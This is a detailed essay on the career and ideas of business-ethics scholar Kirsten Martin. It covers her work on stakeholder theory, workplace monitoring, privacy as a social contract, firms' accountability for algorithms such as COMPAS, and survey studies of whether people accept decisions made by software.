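# The career of Kirsten Martin, scholar of business and technology ethics

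## How did an engineer in telecommunications become a business ethicist?

Kirsten Martin is an American scholar of business ethics who studies privacy, algorithms and what companies owe the people their technology affects. Since 1 July 2025 she has been dean of the Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy at Carnegie Mellon University. Before that she was a professor at George Washington University and at the University of Notre Dame, where she also directed a university-wide center on the ethics of technology. She came to business ethics from engineering and jobs in industry, and earned her doctorate at a business school.

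Most of the dates below come from announcements by her employers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean* dates her deanship, the University of Notre Dame's *Kirsten Martin joins Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center* (2020) dates her move to Indiana, and *Kirsten Martin named director of Notre Dame's Technology Ethics Center* (Fox, 2021) dates her directorship. The years of her graduate degrees come from Experience Darden's *Darden PhD Spotlight* (2022), a podcast episode from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business.

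- Early 1990s: coder at a consulting firm, then a job at a telecommunications company
- 1999: MBA, Darden School of Business
- 2006: doctorate, Darden School of Business
- By 2018: associate professor at George Washington University, and by April 2020 also chair of its Strategic Management and Public Policy department
- 2020: professor of technology ethics at the University of Notre Dame
- 1 July 2021 to 2023: director of the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center (ND-TEC)
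- 1 July 2025 to the present: dean of Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon University

### From the network to Darden

Martin's first degree, from the University of Michigan, was in industrial and operations engineering, the study of how to arrange people, machines and information so that a system runs with little waste. She then wrote code for a consulting firm and moved to a telecommunications company. This was presumably Sprint, where she developed corporate strategy and internet solutions before her academic career, according to author notes on The Portobello Bookshop's *Bidhan L Parmar* page.

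Martin traces her change of career to those jobs. ExpertFile's *Kirsten Martin*, a profile for journalists, reproduces the opening of a December 2025 *Pittsburgh Business Times* interview. According to the interviewer, Martin first encountered the moral side of technology while "building out the backbone of the internet", the high-capacity lines that carry traffic between smaller networks, when she saw that business decisions could directly affect consumers and society. Such work could raise moral questions because a carrier has to decide which towns get capacity first, what its equipment records about the traffic, and which employees may look at the records, and most of the people affected never hear about these decisions.

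This recollection comes some thirty years later, and careers tend to look more orderly in retrospect, but her early publications are consistent with it. Three of the four oldest articles in the publication list on the Mendoza College of Business page *Kirsten Martin* concern technology in companies.

Ethics was unusually hard to avoid at Darden, where Martin took her MBA. The Darden School of Business' *Darden Report Winter 2021* (2021) notes that it has been part of the mandatory curriculum for decades. The school's best-known ethicist, then as now, was R. Edward Freeman, a philosopher by training who came as a visiting associate professor in 1986 and took up a lasting post in 1987. Li, who interviewed Freeman for the Academy of International Business, puts his Google Scholar citations at over 146,000. Freeman also knew something of Martin's old industry, as his CV (Freeman, 2024) lists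 a 1978 article on technology assessment in telecommunications and a 1983 article on the industry's strategic problems.

The same CV lists eight works that Freeman wrote with Martin between 2003 and 2020. It does not list his doctoral students, so it does not show whether he supervised her. Andrew Wicks, another Darden ethicist, was probably on her dissertation committee. Wicks (2019) includes the surname Martin in a list of students whose committees he sat on, next to that of Bidhan Parmar, who also became her co-author.

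### Stakeholder theory and the separation thesis

Everything Martin wrote at Darden draws on two of Freeman's ideas. The older is stakeholder theory, the view that managers should run a firm for everyone it affects, not only its shareholders. In *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984), Freeman defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect an organisation's pursuit of its goals or is affected by it. Stakeholders usually include customers, suppliers, employees, investors and local communities. Some critics miss that shareholders are still stakeholders under this theory, though without automatic priority over the others.

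Suppose a supermarket buys bread from a small bakery for $10,000 a month and pays after 30 days. The finance department proposes paying after 90 days instead. The supermarket would then owe the bakery about $30,000 at a time instead of $10,000, so the bakery would in effect be lending it an extra $20,000 without interest. This would improve the supermarket's working capital. A manager who follows stakeholder theory also has to ask whether the bakery agreed to the loan, whether it can afford it, and what happens to its staff if it can't.

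Freeman rejects the idea that talk about business and talk about ethics can be kept apart, which he calls the separation thesis. He introduced it in a 1994 article, *The Politics of Stakeholder Theory*, as the belief that calling something a business decision implies nothing moral about it, and that calling something a moral decision implies nothing about business. On this view, the finance department might answer that the payment schedule is a business decision and that fairness to bakeries is a separate matter, perhaps one for the charity budget. But the 90-day rule already determines who will bear a cost, whether or not anybody in the meeting uses a moral word. In later work, Freeman turned the point into questions that a manager can ask about any decision: for whom does it create or destroy value, who benefits and who is harmed, and whose rights and values does it serve?

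An obvious objection is that at least some statements about business seem to be free of ethics. An accountant can correctly calculate that the 90-day rule frees $20,000 in cash, whether or not the rule is fair. A critic can add that if every decision is an ethical one, calling a decision "ethical" no longer distinguishes it from any other. The Swedish philosopher Joakim Sandberg made a more careful version of the complaint in *Understanding the Separation Thesis* (2008). He pointed out that people who reject the thesis are rejecting several different claims under one name, including claims about what words mean and about how managers ought to decide, and that some of these are much easier to reject than others.

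Freeman and Jared Harris defended the rejection in the same year, in *The Impossibility of the Separation Thesis*. They argued that trying to separate the facts of business from its values is hopeless as well as harmful, because the language people use to describe business already mixes the two. Words such as "waste", "risk" and "performance" are examples. Saying that a worker performs well both describes the work and approves of it.

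The reply works better against the finance department than against the accountant. A choice about payment terms always affects someone, so the finance department can't easily dismiss it as "just business." But the reply doesn't show that the $20,000 figure contains a moral judgment. The weaker claim is enough for Martin, who needed only the premise that no business decision is exempt from moral assessment. She later made the same claim about machines.

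### Two papers with Freeman

Martin published two articles with Freeman before she finished her doctorate. Both appeared in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, more than a decade before he became one of its editors.

The earlier article was about surveillance at work. By the early 2000s employers could read their staff's email and log the websites they visited, and lawyers, unions, civil libertarians and managers were debating the practice. In *Some Problems with Employee Monitoring*, Martin and Freeman (2003) sorted this debate into seven key arguments and examined each in turn. They found that people on every side used the same arguments, that none was conclusive, and that each left managers with further practical and moral questions. They proposed a broader inquiry centered on ethics and sketched how it might go.

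Opponents often share arguments. A hospital clerk can object that a program that records her screen invades her privacy, while the hospital can defend it as protecting patients' privacy, because it stops clerks from reading the files of patients they know. Appealing to privacy therefore can't settle the dispute. Later writers on workplace surveillance cite the 2003 paper mostly for the harms of monitoring, which makes it sound more one-sided than its conclusion was. They cite it for the claims that monitoring pushes employees to think as the employer wishes, reducing their creativity and autonomy, and that it causes stress and physical complaints.

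Employers most readily defend monitoring by arguing that it raises productivity, and that claim is no more settled now than it was then. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics institute at DePauw University in Indiana, reports that careful monitoring raises output in some cases but lowers it in others by damaging trust, autonomy and morale. The institute also argues, closer to Martin and Freeman's view, that even if the software reliably made workers more productive, that alone would not justify it, because a more efficient company does not always benefit the public. It may pollute, for example, or sell something addictive.

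Martin has continued to comment on the subject. In March 2024 Bloomberg asked her about office phone booths that could measure the stress of the people inside. ExpertFile quotes her reply that sharing a heart rate with a doctor is one thing, but "it's a privacy violation for it to be known by your workplace". She also doubted that such data would stay aggregated, and expected it to be broken down by individual eventually.

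*The Separation of Technology and Ethics in Business Ethics* (Martin and Freeman, 2004), the second article, is the more ambitious of the two. In it, Martin and Freeman extended Freeman's criticism of managers to their fellow business ethicists. They argued that business ethicists had learned to distrust the separation of business from ethics, but then made a similar separation between technology and ethics without noticing. An author can overlook the design of a technology by treating it as a neutral tool, so that moral questions begin only when somebody uses it, or by treating it as an outside force with "impacts" to which companies must respond.

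To correct this they borrowed from science and technology studies (STS), a field in which sociologists, historians and philosophers examine how social choices shape technologies and how technologies shape social life. On this view, a device carries some of the priorities of the people who made it. To take an example that is not theirs, a call center might choose between two monitoring programs. One counts each worker's calls and pauses by the minute and ranks the staff on a screen that everyone can see. The other records nothing about ordinary work and alerts a supervisor only when someone opens a customer file without a call in progress. A company might buy either of them "for security and performance", but only the first lets a manager see every trip to the toilet. A programmer made that choice before the company wrote any policy on monitoring, so an ethicist who starts with the policy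 misses it.

Martin and Freeman called their alternative pragmatic, after the American philosophical tradition that judges a distinction by what it helps people to do. They had models close at hand in Freeman and Wicks's 1998 article, which brought pragmatism into the study of organisations, and in Wicks's 1996 work on overcoming the separation thesis. A pragmatist would ask whether separating technology from values helps anyone to see and handle moral problems, and Martin and Freeman thought it made this harder. They argued that a richer idea of technology would let business ethicists analyse a broader range of dilemmas and decisions.

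The 2004 argument establishes only that ethicists should examine design, and that "it's only a tool" is a claim that needs evidence in each case. A sceptic could accept the call-center example and still ask how widely it applies, since a spreadsheet or a length of copper wire seems to favor no one in particular, and engineers can't foresee most of what people will do with what they build. Because the argument is conceptual, it doesn't show how much of the harm in a given case comes from the design and how much from the people using it, which bears on whom to hold responsible.

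Martin then wrote *Internet Technologies in China* (2008) alone. In it she complained that STS scholars had traced the moral importance of technology, and of the people who make and manage it, in far more detail than business ethicists had. She focused on the managers, whose influence she considered morally important in its own right. Ten years later she applied the same reasoning to algorithms.

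### From "Stakeholder Capitalism" to *The Power of And*

Some of Martin's work with Freeman had little to do with technology. In 2007 Freeman, Martin and Parmar published "Stakeholder Capitalism", again in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. Capitalism is often pictured as a contest for scarce resources among self-interested people, in which ethics can only restrain the players. If ethics is part of every business decision, something must be wrong with that picture. "Stakeholder Capitalism" argues that it rests on too simple a view of human beings and directs attention to capturing value, when the more interesting question is how people create it.

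They offered six principles in its place. People create value because they can satisfy their needs jointly, through voluntary agreements that they mostly keep. A business has to deal with all its stakeholders. The parties to an agreement must take responsibility for its effects, including harm to outsiders. People act from many motives, including self-interest. Cooperation among stakeholders keeps producing new sources of value. Competition emerges when stakeholders are free to take their business or labor elsewhere, so it is a result of the system rather than its foundation. Freeman made the same point more bluntly in an interview with Poets&Quants (2018), a news site about business schools. He said he was optimistic about capitalism, provided that people could see business as cooperation to solve problems and stop seeing it as "greedy little bastards out trying to do each other in".

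*The Power of And: Responsible Business Without Trade-Offs* (2020), by the same three authors, is the version for general readers. The "and" in the title refers to pairs that managers tend to treat as alternatives. The book argues for combining purpose and profit, stakeholders and shareholders, business's place in society and in markets, people's full humanity and their economic interests, and business and ethics. The last pair restates the 1994 rejection of the separation thesis in plainer words.

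Poets&Quants had already asked Freeman and Parmar whether ethical rules would slow innovation in Silicon Valley, citing Facebook's old motto, "Move Fast and Break Things." They answered that responsibility and innovation are compatible. Perhaps they are, but a company that checks how strangers might abuse its platform before releasing it will usually release it later, and a rival may launch first.

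Anant Sundaram and Andrew Inkpen had argued in 2004 that managers should keep shareholder value as their goal. People often defend that position by saying that someone who must serve several groups has no rule for choosing between them. Freeman, Wicks and Parmar replied that shareholders are stakeholders too, and that a company makes money for them by making something worthwhile for the others. That is often true. Suppose the bakery borrows at 12 percent a year and the supermarket at 4 percent. Borrowing the extra $20,000 costs the bakery $2,400 a year, while doing without it costs the supermarket only $800. If the supermarket keeps paying after 30 days and the bakery cuts its annual bill by $1,600, each is $800 better off than under the 90-day rule. A manager who had assumed a trade-off would not have looked for that bargain.

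But the bargain exists only because the two interest rates differ. If the supermarket also borrows at 12 percent, every dollar the bakery saves is a dollar the supermarket loses, and no discount leaves both better off. The manager can still use Freeman's questions to find out who bears the cost, but not to decide how to weigh the bakery's loss against the supermarket's gain.

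## What did she work on at George Washington University?

Martin worked at the Catholic University of America in Washington, D.C., before she moved across the city to George Washington University. Announcements of her later appointments don't mention the Catholic University post, but she gave that university as her address in *Diminished or Just Different?* (Martin, 2012), which she submitted in December 2010. By the time she published a survey of phone users from 2013 and 2014, she was at George Washington, where she stayed until 2020. She held the Lindner-Gambal chair in business ethics there and headed the Strategic Management and Public Policy department.

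Martin was almost certainly an associate professor, the rank below full professor, at George Washington. The University of Notre Dame called her the Lindner-Gambal Associate Professor in April 2020, while she still held the job, and the Society for Business Ethics (SBE, 2018) also listed her as an associate professor. Carnegie Mellon University called her the Lindner-Gambal Professor in 2025, but it probably just shortened the title. The SBE profile mentions neither the named chair nor the headship, so she may have acquired both in her last two years there, though short profiles leave things out.

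### Privacy as a social contract

Martin's paper on employee monitoring had shown that opponents in a dispute can both appeal to privacy. Her next project was to work out what they might mean by it.

Scholars had two standard accounts of what makes information private. On the access view, information is private as long as other people can't get at it. On the control view, it is private as long as the person it concerns decides who receives it. Companies apply the control view through notice and consent. A company publishes a policy, the customer clicks "OK", and the company then does whatever the policy permits.

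Suppose a gym member tells her trainer about an old knee injury, and the gym sells that information to a health insurer. Most people would say that the gym had wronged her. They probably wouldn't say so if the trainer had only warned a colleague who was taking over the class. But on the access view, the member gave up her privacy when she told the trainer, and on the control view, she may have given it up when she joined, if the membership form mentioned "partners".

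Martin argues that people share information under rules they rarely state. In her social contract approach, privacy consists of these rules, which the people in a given relationship have tacitly agreed on. The gym member hasn't given up her privacy by sharing information, because she shared it on the understanding that the gym would use it to keep her knee safe.

Much of this comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under her theory of contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Patients expect a doctor to ask about their medical history but resent the same question from a colleague. Martin wrote the competing theories as functions. On the access view, privacy norms depend on the information and how accessible it is. On the control view, they depend on the information and control over it. For Nissenbaum, they depend on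 the information, the individuals and the context, so nobody can classify a fact as private without knowing who is passing it to whom, and where.

Nissenbaum herself saw a weakness in this. If a group's habits define privacy, a warehouse whose staff have got used to cameras in the changing room has no privacy problem. Martin addressed this with integrative social contracts theory, which the business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee published in 1994. Under their theory, each community can develop its own moral rules, but a rule binds members only if they have consented to it and are free to object or leave. The camera rule would not bind the staff if the warehouse dismissed anyone who complained. Martin also allowed for a hypothetical contract, based on what reasonable people would have agreed to under those conditions.

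This fixes the theory only where people can leave. A warehouse worker with rent due often can't, and a phone customer gains nothing by switching if every carrier sells the same data. Martin has used the example of Verizon, which offered other businesses a service that mapped where its phone customers went. The customers had accepted the terms, but in her view Verizon still owes them more than a notice because it is a party to the unwritten agreement. She adds that if a firm only has to give notice, it has an incentive to do that and carry on, however outrageous the practice.

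But an unwritten agreement is hard to interpret, and companies tend to interpret it in their own favor, so Martin needed a way to find out what the rules were.

### Athletes, project teams and secrets

She used a factorial vignette survey, in which respondents rate short scenarios whose details vary at random. The researcher can then estimate how much each detail affects the ratings without asking respondents to explain their judgments, which people often can't do.

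In the 2012 study, every story concerned a male college student who learned something about a teammate and passed it on the next day. In one, Ryan sees a Facebook item about a teammate's problems with his mother and tells the rest of his project team, including the professor. Martin varied six things:

- the team, either a varsity athletic team or a project team for a required class
- whether the student was new or senior
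- whether the teammate shared the information willingly, shared it reluctantly after other students chided him, or let it slip without realising
- the information itself, which could be housing plans, team business, a date that went badly, family problems or an embarrassing medical condition
- the setting, with five versions that included email and Facebook
- which of four audiences heard it

There were 1,200 possible stories (2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 5 × 4). Heads of departments and teams at one institution forwarded the survey to their members, and 831 people took part, about half of them undergraduates. They gave 21,187 ratings on a five-point scale from 0 ("expected to share") to 4 ("wrong to share").

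No single statistical model fitted all the ratings, as one should have if everybody had the same definition of privacy. Martin then compared male varsity athletes, the insiders to a men's team, with three groups of outsiders. The table gives her odds ratios for the athletic-team stories. Each is the factor by which a detail multiplied the odds of a harsher rating, compared with information that the teammate shared willingly (first column) or that was already public (the other two columns).

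| Respondents | Reluctantly shared | Failed date | Medical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male varsity athletes | no effect | no effect | 5.1 |
| Female varsity athletes | 3.3 | no effect | 4.6 |
| Men who never played | 1.9 | 3.4 | 11.2 |
| Women who never played | 4.5 | 2.4 | 7.3 |

The 4.5 means that if a woman who never played a sport had an even chance of rating some story above a given point on the scale, learning that other students pressed the teammate to talk would raise that chance to about 82 percent. Male athletes didn't seem to care about the pressure, but they did care about medical secrets. Their standards changed when the story moved to a class project, where a failed date multiplied their odds of a harsher rating by 5.5.

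Martin concluded that people who don't fit a researcher's definition of privacy have different expectations, but not necessarily weaker ones. The male athletes in her survey did have slightly weaker expectations, though still strong ones. They gave the athletic-team stories a mean rating of 2.84, against 3.16 from women who never played, a statistically significant difference. Martin also concluded that outsiders are bad at guessing a group's rules, and recommended that managers ask the people concerned, through focus groups or surveys like hers.

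The evidence is also weaker than the total of 21,187 ratings suggests. The four groups supplied only about 5,100 of them. Male athletes supplied 786, which would be around thirty men at the survey's average of some 25 ratings per person. With so few men, a modest effect can easily fail a test of statistical significance, so "no effect" may be too strong. Martin also tried other ways of grouping respondents and dropped them when the models fitted badly, which makes a chance pattern more likely. Sex is also hard to separate from experience of the team. On reluctantly shared information, the female athletes differed more from the male athletes than the men who had never played did.

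One null result is a problem for the theory. Martin used the student's seniority as a proxy for consent, reasoning that a newcomer hasn't yet learned the team's rules, but seniority made no difference in any model. She suspected that the measure was poor. If so, the study leaves the contractual part of her theory untested, though it still supports the claim, which Nissenbaum also makes, that privacy norms vary between groups. Martin acknowledged that culture or personality might explain some of the differences, and that ratings measure attitudes rather than what people would do.

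Her later surveys were larger and closer to business. The phone survey collected 77,480 ratings from 1,915 people in four rounds, and tested whether their expectations depended on what they were using the phone for and who was collecting the data. In *Measuring Privacy*, she and Nissenbaum examined the work of Alan Westin, whose polls had divided the public into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". Those categories supported regulation by notice and choice, since a pragmatist can presumably read a policy and decide whether to accept its terms. Martin and Nissenbaum repeated key parts of the older surveys and added vignettes that specified the context, which people had been left to imagine when answering the original questions.

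In *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, she took on the related puzzle of why people say they value privacy and then hand over their data. Martin pointed out that this is puzzling only if people give up their expectations of privacy when they disclose something, or treat privacy as a preference they readily trade away. The gym member did neither. Martin ran four vignette surveys that compared the importance of privacy norms with the benefits of sharing data and with plain violations such as security breaches. She then used a trust game, in which people decide how much to risk on a partner, to measure how far a breach of the norms reduces people's willingness to deal with a company.

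### Who answers for an algorithm

In their 2004 paper, Martin and Freeman had argued that technology is not neutral. Martin extended that claim in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2017) to software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. She posted a draft in October 2017, and the *Journal of Business Ethics* published the article online in 2018 and in print in 2019.

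The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, funded some of this work. According to her Notre Dame profile, she has received three grants from the foundation, and SBE says they were for work on privacy, technology and ethics. One of them, award 1649415, supported the algorithms article.

Martin's main example was COMPAS, a set of programs that estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. A Wisconsin judge cited its scores in sentencing a man to six years in prison. *Note de lecture, UE 902 EC 5* (Vacher, 2022), a French student's critical summary of Martin's article, describes how she used the case.

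She starts from the premise that algorithms are value-laden, meaning that their design favors some moral outcomes over others. COMPAS has moral consequences because it was often wrong and its errors differed by race. The news organisation ProPublica found that only 20 percent of the people it predicted would commit violent crimes did so, and that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely re-offenders more often than white ones. COMPAS can also undercut principles of justice because it uses facts that defendants can't change, such as their parents' criminal records. And it diminishes their rights because the company keeps the formula secret, so they can't see or contest it.

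Martin took her next premise, about the division of labor, from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who wrote about automatic doors. A doorman has to make sure the door doesn't hit anyone. If a shop replaces him with a motor and a sensor, the duty remains, and whether customers get hurt depends on choices an engineer made earlier. Similarly, the designer of an algorithm chooses which parts of a decision people will still make and which the software will take over.

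Martin concluded from these premises that a firm is responsible for the effects of its algorithm if it designed the algorithm so that people can't take responsibility for the decision. For example, a parole board might turn a prisoner down because the software counted his cousin's arrest as his. If the program lists the arrest and lets him dispute it, but the board ignores him, the board is to blame. If the program shows only a score of "8 out of 10", neither he nor the board can find the mistake. Because the firm chose that design, it is responsible, on Martin's argument, for the extra time he spends in prison.

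A year later, Martin (2019) restated the argument for managers in *Designing Ethical Algorithms*. She argued that because all decisions, by people or software, sometimes go wrong, an ethical algorithm needs a way for people to identify mistakes, judge how serious they are and correct them. How serious a mistake is depends on the case. Early in hiring, an employer that wants a diverse pool should be willing to interview a few unsuitable people, while at the final stage, hiring the wrong person may be the mistake it most wants to avoid. Martin accepted that a firm may be excused for a mistake it didn't intend, but not for failing to provide a way to deal with mistakes.

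### Objections to the accountability argument

Companies often reply that they can't foresee every use of a product and that the buyer decides what to do with it. Martin had opened her 2008 article on China with several examples of this defense, including a remark by Cisco's Mark Chandler that "Cisco sells the same equipment to China that we sell worldwide."

Martin argues that a firm that sells an algorithm for a particular decision takes part in that decision. The firm can't predict each error, but it can predict that some will occur and know whether its design lets anyone catch them. This argument applies well to the maker of a risk score for courts, but less well to the maker of a general program for ranking any list of names, which a landlord might use on tenants without telling anybody.

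Martin's argument gives a reason to hold the maker of secret software responsible in addition to the court that chose to use it. The American public seems to agree that the court remains responsible. In survey experiments on three representative US samples, summarised in the foundation's repository, researchers found no sign that an algorithm's advice changed how much people blamed a judge, compared with other advice. Respondents assigned more blame when they thought a judge had abdicated responsibility by agreeing with the software.

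COMPAS is also a less clear case than it seems, because a judge can disregard the score. The secrecy prevents the judge from checking the reasons for the score, but the judge can still take responsibility for the sentence. A firm could exploit this by adding an "approve" button and having a tired official press it hundreds of times a day. To close that loophole, Martin has to require that people have a real chance to find and correct mistakes, which is roughly what she did in 2019.

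Even if a firm opened up its software as Martin wanted, the people using it might behave just as before. The same repository summarises an experiment in which eight sitting state judges received risk scores, along with explanations of how each score would change if the facts were slightly different. The judges first mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood the explanations, they ignored them because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Eight judges are too few to settle the question.

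Vacher objects that some unfairness is impossible for any firm to remove. He cites a 2016 proof by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan that an imperfect risk score can't meet certain standards of fairness all at once when groups re-offend at different rates. For example, suppose "high risk" means a 60 percent chance of re-offending and "low risk" means a 10 percent chance, whichever group a person belongs to. In a group where 50 of every 100 people re-offend, the score must label 80 as high risk, including 32 of the 50 who will not re-offend. In a group where 20 of every 100 re-offend, it must label 20 as high risk, including 8 of the 80 who will not. Each label means the same thing in both groups, but the score wrongly labels as high risk 64 percent of the people who will not re-offend in the first group and 10 percent in the second.

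Vacher concludes that firms can't always be responsible for the results, and that the state should first decide where such tools are acceptable. Given the proof, a firm can't be blamed for failing to meet every standard at once. But somebody still has to choose which standard to give up, and if the firm made that choice in secret, Martin's argument applies to it. Vacher has a stronger argument about machine-learning models that even their makers can't fully interpret. Martin can reply that the firm didn't have to sell such a model for parole decisions, but that implies that some products should stay off the market, and a legislature is better placed than a vendor to enforce that.

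Algorithms also change after the sale. Buhmann, Paßmann and Fieseler (2020), in *Managing Algorithmic Accountability*, considered accountability elusive partly for this reason. If a hiring program learns from an employer's decisions for two years, its faults may then come more from the employer than from the vendor.

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson criticised the wider debate for concentrating on algorithms and their opacity. She described accountability as a social practice that needs both someone who owes an account and a forum that can demand it and impose sanctions. Martin argues that the firm owes the account, but the prisoner with the cousin's arrest on his file still needs a court or regulator to make the firm give it.

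## What did she do at Notre Dame, and where did she go next?

In the autumn of 2020, Martin became the University of Notre Dame's first William P. and Hazel B. White Professor of Technology Ethics. She held the post as a tenured professor of information technology, analytics and operations in the Mendoza College of Business. Mark McKenna, a law professor and then acting director of the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center, wanted her as an "anchor member" of the center's team. According to the University of Notre Dame, he valued her practical experience as well as her scholarship.

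Martin took over the center from McKenna, its founding director, on 1 July 2021. Fox said the center's mission was to support research from several disciplines on how technology affects humanity, to help develop courses in technology ethics, and to work with companies, nonprofits and government agencies on technology policy. Martin called the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab the center's "applied research arm". IBM is an awkward partner because it sells some of the technology that an ethics center might want to criticise, but it can also show researchers how a company makes its decisions.

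Under Martin, the center launched a 15-credit undergraduate minor in technology ethics, which was new in November 2022. The center also funded one of her own studies, although she had submitted the resulting article two months before she became director.

Her directorship ended in 2023, and she kept the White professorship until she left Notre Dame in 2025. Neither Notre Dame's profile of her nor Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of her next job gives a reason for the change or names her successor at the center.

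### When people accept a decision made by software

Martin had argued in 2018 that a firm is responsible for its algorithm if the design prevents anyone else from taking responsibility for it. She and Ari Waldman, a law professor at Northeastern University, then studied whether the public accepts decisions made by algorithms. They focused on perceived legitimacy, which is how far people regard a decision, or the body that makes it, as rightful and acceptable. They published one study of companies and one of government in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use.

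Like her work on privacy, both studies used factorial vignette surveys. For the company study, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent read 20 to 30 short stories. In one, a program chooses songs for a playlist, but they are nothing like the music the user enjoys. The program relied partly on the user's race, and the user learns that an outside firm audits the program every year. Respondents moved a slider to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate", and the researchers scored the answers from −100 to 100.

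The stories covered online ads, music, the removal of videos, hiring and insurance claims. The result was either good or bad for the person concerned. Some stories added that the program relied partly on online activity, the day of the week or race. Some mentioned a safeguard, which could be a notice that a computer had made the decision, an assessment of the program's impact, a yearly audit, a professional who oversaw the program, or an appeal to a review board.

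Martin and Waldman feared that a detail like race would outweigh the others, so they ran nine surveys over four months with different combinations of details. The samples total 4,227 respondents, who gave 113,215 ratings.

People were much less willing to accept software in important decisions. When the stories gave only the type of decision, hiring and insurance scored 47 points lower than ads and music. Ads and music scored about 51 with no result stated and 50 with a good one, but fell to −9 with a bad one. Hiring and insurance scored about 4 with no result stated, 23 with a good one and −3 with a bad one. People seem to assume that a music program will work, but to need a good result before they accept a hiring program.

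The table shows the average scores across all five types of decision. Each row comes from a separate survey, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

| What the story added | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 33 | −4 |
| An appeal | 36 | 18 |
| Use of race | −34 | −44 |
| Use of race, and an appeal | −25 | −33 |

The right to appeal closed about half of the gap between how people judged a bad result and a good one, but it did little to improve their view of a decision that relied on race. People even judged a favorable decision that used race more harshly than an unfavorable one that didn't mention it.

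The other safeguards did worse than Martin and Waldman had expected. In stories with no stated result, an appeal scored 4.5 points higher than notice alone, but an audit scored 3 points lower, and human oversight and an impact assessment each scored between 6 and 7 points lower. When the stories included results, the audit scored slightly higher than notice, human oversight made no clear difference, and the impact assessment still scored lower.

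One of the nine surveys replaced the software with human decision-makers. On the same mix of results and grounds, decisions made by people averaged −17 and those made by software averaged −21. The difference is small compared with the effect of race, and suggests that respondents cared more about the reasons for a decision than about who or what made it.

Martin and Waldman concluded that lawmakers should consider limiting what algorithms may use, since procedural safeguards do little to make decisions acceptable. They criticised Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, for relying on procedure. But Article 22 includes a right to contest a decision, which is close to the one safeguard that helped in their surveys. Their evidence is stronger against laws that require only notices or impact assessments.

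A limit on inputs would also be harder to write than the surveys suggest. A lender can leave race out of its program and still use postcodes that closely track it. A developer may also need data on race to find out whether a program treats groups differently. Respondents read only stories in which a decision was "partly based on" race, so they could not tell whether the program discriminated or used race to correct for discrimination.

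### Government software and the overseer

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin asked 294 people to rate government decisions made by software and 305 to rate the same decisions made by officials. Each respondent read 30 stories about which potholes to fix, which schools to fund, where to send police patrols, what health services a patient receives or which prisoners to parole. Every story gave an error rate between 10 and 50 percent. The data used in the decisions came either from people's web browsing or from information collected for that purpose.

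For software, the average score fell from 18 when 10 percent of decisions were wrong to −26 when half were. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the score by about 11 points for software and about 15 for officials, so respondents judged officials more harshly for the same mistakes. They also judged officials more harshly for using browsing data, which lowered the score by 23 points for officials and 8 for software. Waldman and Martin suggested that people may doubt that an official can make sense of such a large and varied set of data.

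Human oversight worked well here, although it had not helped companies. Software overseen by a professional averaged 9, compared with −4 when the government only notified citizens and −26 when it did neither. Officials deciding without software averaged −9. Oversight scored 19 points higher than notice for parole, but the difference for potholes was not statistically significant.

Almost the same sentence about hiring a professional helped a government but not a company, perhaps because every government story included mistakes for the overseer to catch, while in the company stories an overseer may have hinted at a problem readers hadn't thought of. People may also expect more supervision from a state than from a music service. Neither study tested these explanations. The −26 is also hard to interpret, because those stories stated outright that the organisation gave citizens no notice and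 provided no oversight. Most people who encounter such software aren't told this.

The bigger problem is that adding an overseer raised the score even when the decisions did not improve. If a parole program keeps the wrong prisoner in prison 30 percent of the time, and the state hires a professional to oversee it but the rate stays the same, respondents like the arrangement better although the prisoners are no better off. A vendor could therefore win acceptance cheaply by paying for an overseer who changes nothing. Waldman and Martin warned against treating popular acceptance as the only test of a safeguard, and noted that there is reason to think human oversight is not enough.

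Both samples were online workers, and neither was meant to represent the American public. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "legitimate" meant. The effects may therefore differ in size in the wider population, though it would be surprising if the large penalty for using race disappeared.

Later research agrees with parts of this. Sanchez Velez (2025) surveyed 164 people about Dutch local government for *Legit or Not?*, a student thesis at Leiden University, and found that they considered algorithmic decisions less legitimate when the task was complex or no human oversaw it. Martin and Waldman had assumed that a suspect decision also damages the company's reputation. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *When the Automated fire Backfires* that consumers may think a company less ethical if it uses algorithms in personnel decisions. But Vancompernolle Vromman et al. call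 the findings of management research fragmented, because researchers often examine performance or fairness in isolation.

These studies concern software that sorts people or allocates services. A chatbot can give reasons and answer objections. That might make its decisions more acceptable, or it might only make bad decisions sound better, and Martin and Waldman's data can't show which.

### *Ethics of Data and Analytics*

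Martin's book *Ethics of Data and Analytics: Concepts and Cases* also came out in 2022. ExpertFile describes it as offering a framework for responsible data use in business and policy. It is a teaching book that presents ethical theories alongside examples of programs that have helped or harmed people. It starts from her familiar premise that designers make moral choices, and puts more emphasis on who gains or loses power because of a program.

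Handling missing data is one such choice. Martin and Waldman point out that developers have to make assumptions about gaps and outliers, which can bias the finished algorithm. Imagine a lender whose records show no income for 500 of 10,000 past borrowers, most of whom were paid in cash. To clean the data, a developer might delete the 500, which leaves the program with almost no data on cash workers, or enter their income as zero, which leads the program to turn them down.

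### TikTok, Twitter and prayer apps

Martin often commented in the press during these years, mostly about social media. Notre Dame's media page for her lists the remarks below from 2020 to 2023.

In November 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Martin told Quartz that public health and national security were among the most valuable uses of aggregated location data. But in April 2022 she criticised prayer apps built on "selling a point of vulnerability to others". Her social contract approach to privacy explains why she judged the two differently. A person who types a prayer about a failing marriage does so on the understanding that it won't reach an advertiser, whatever the app's terms permit.

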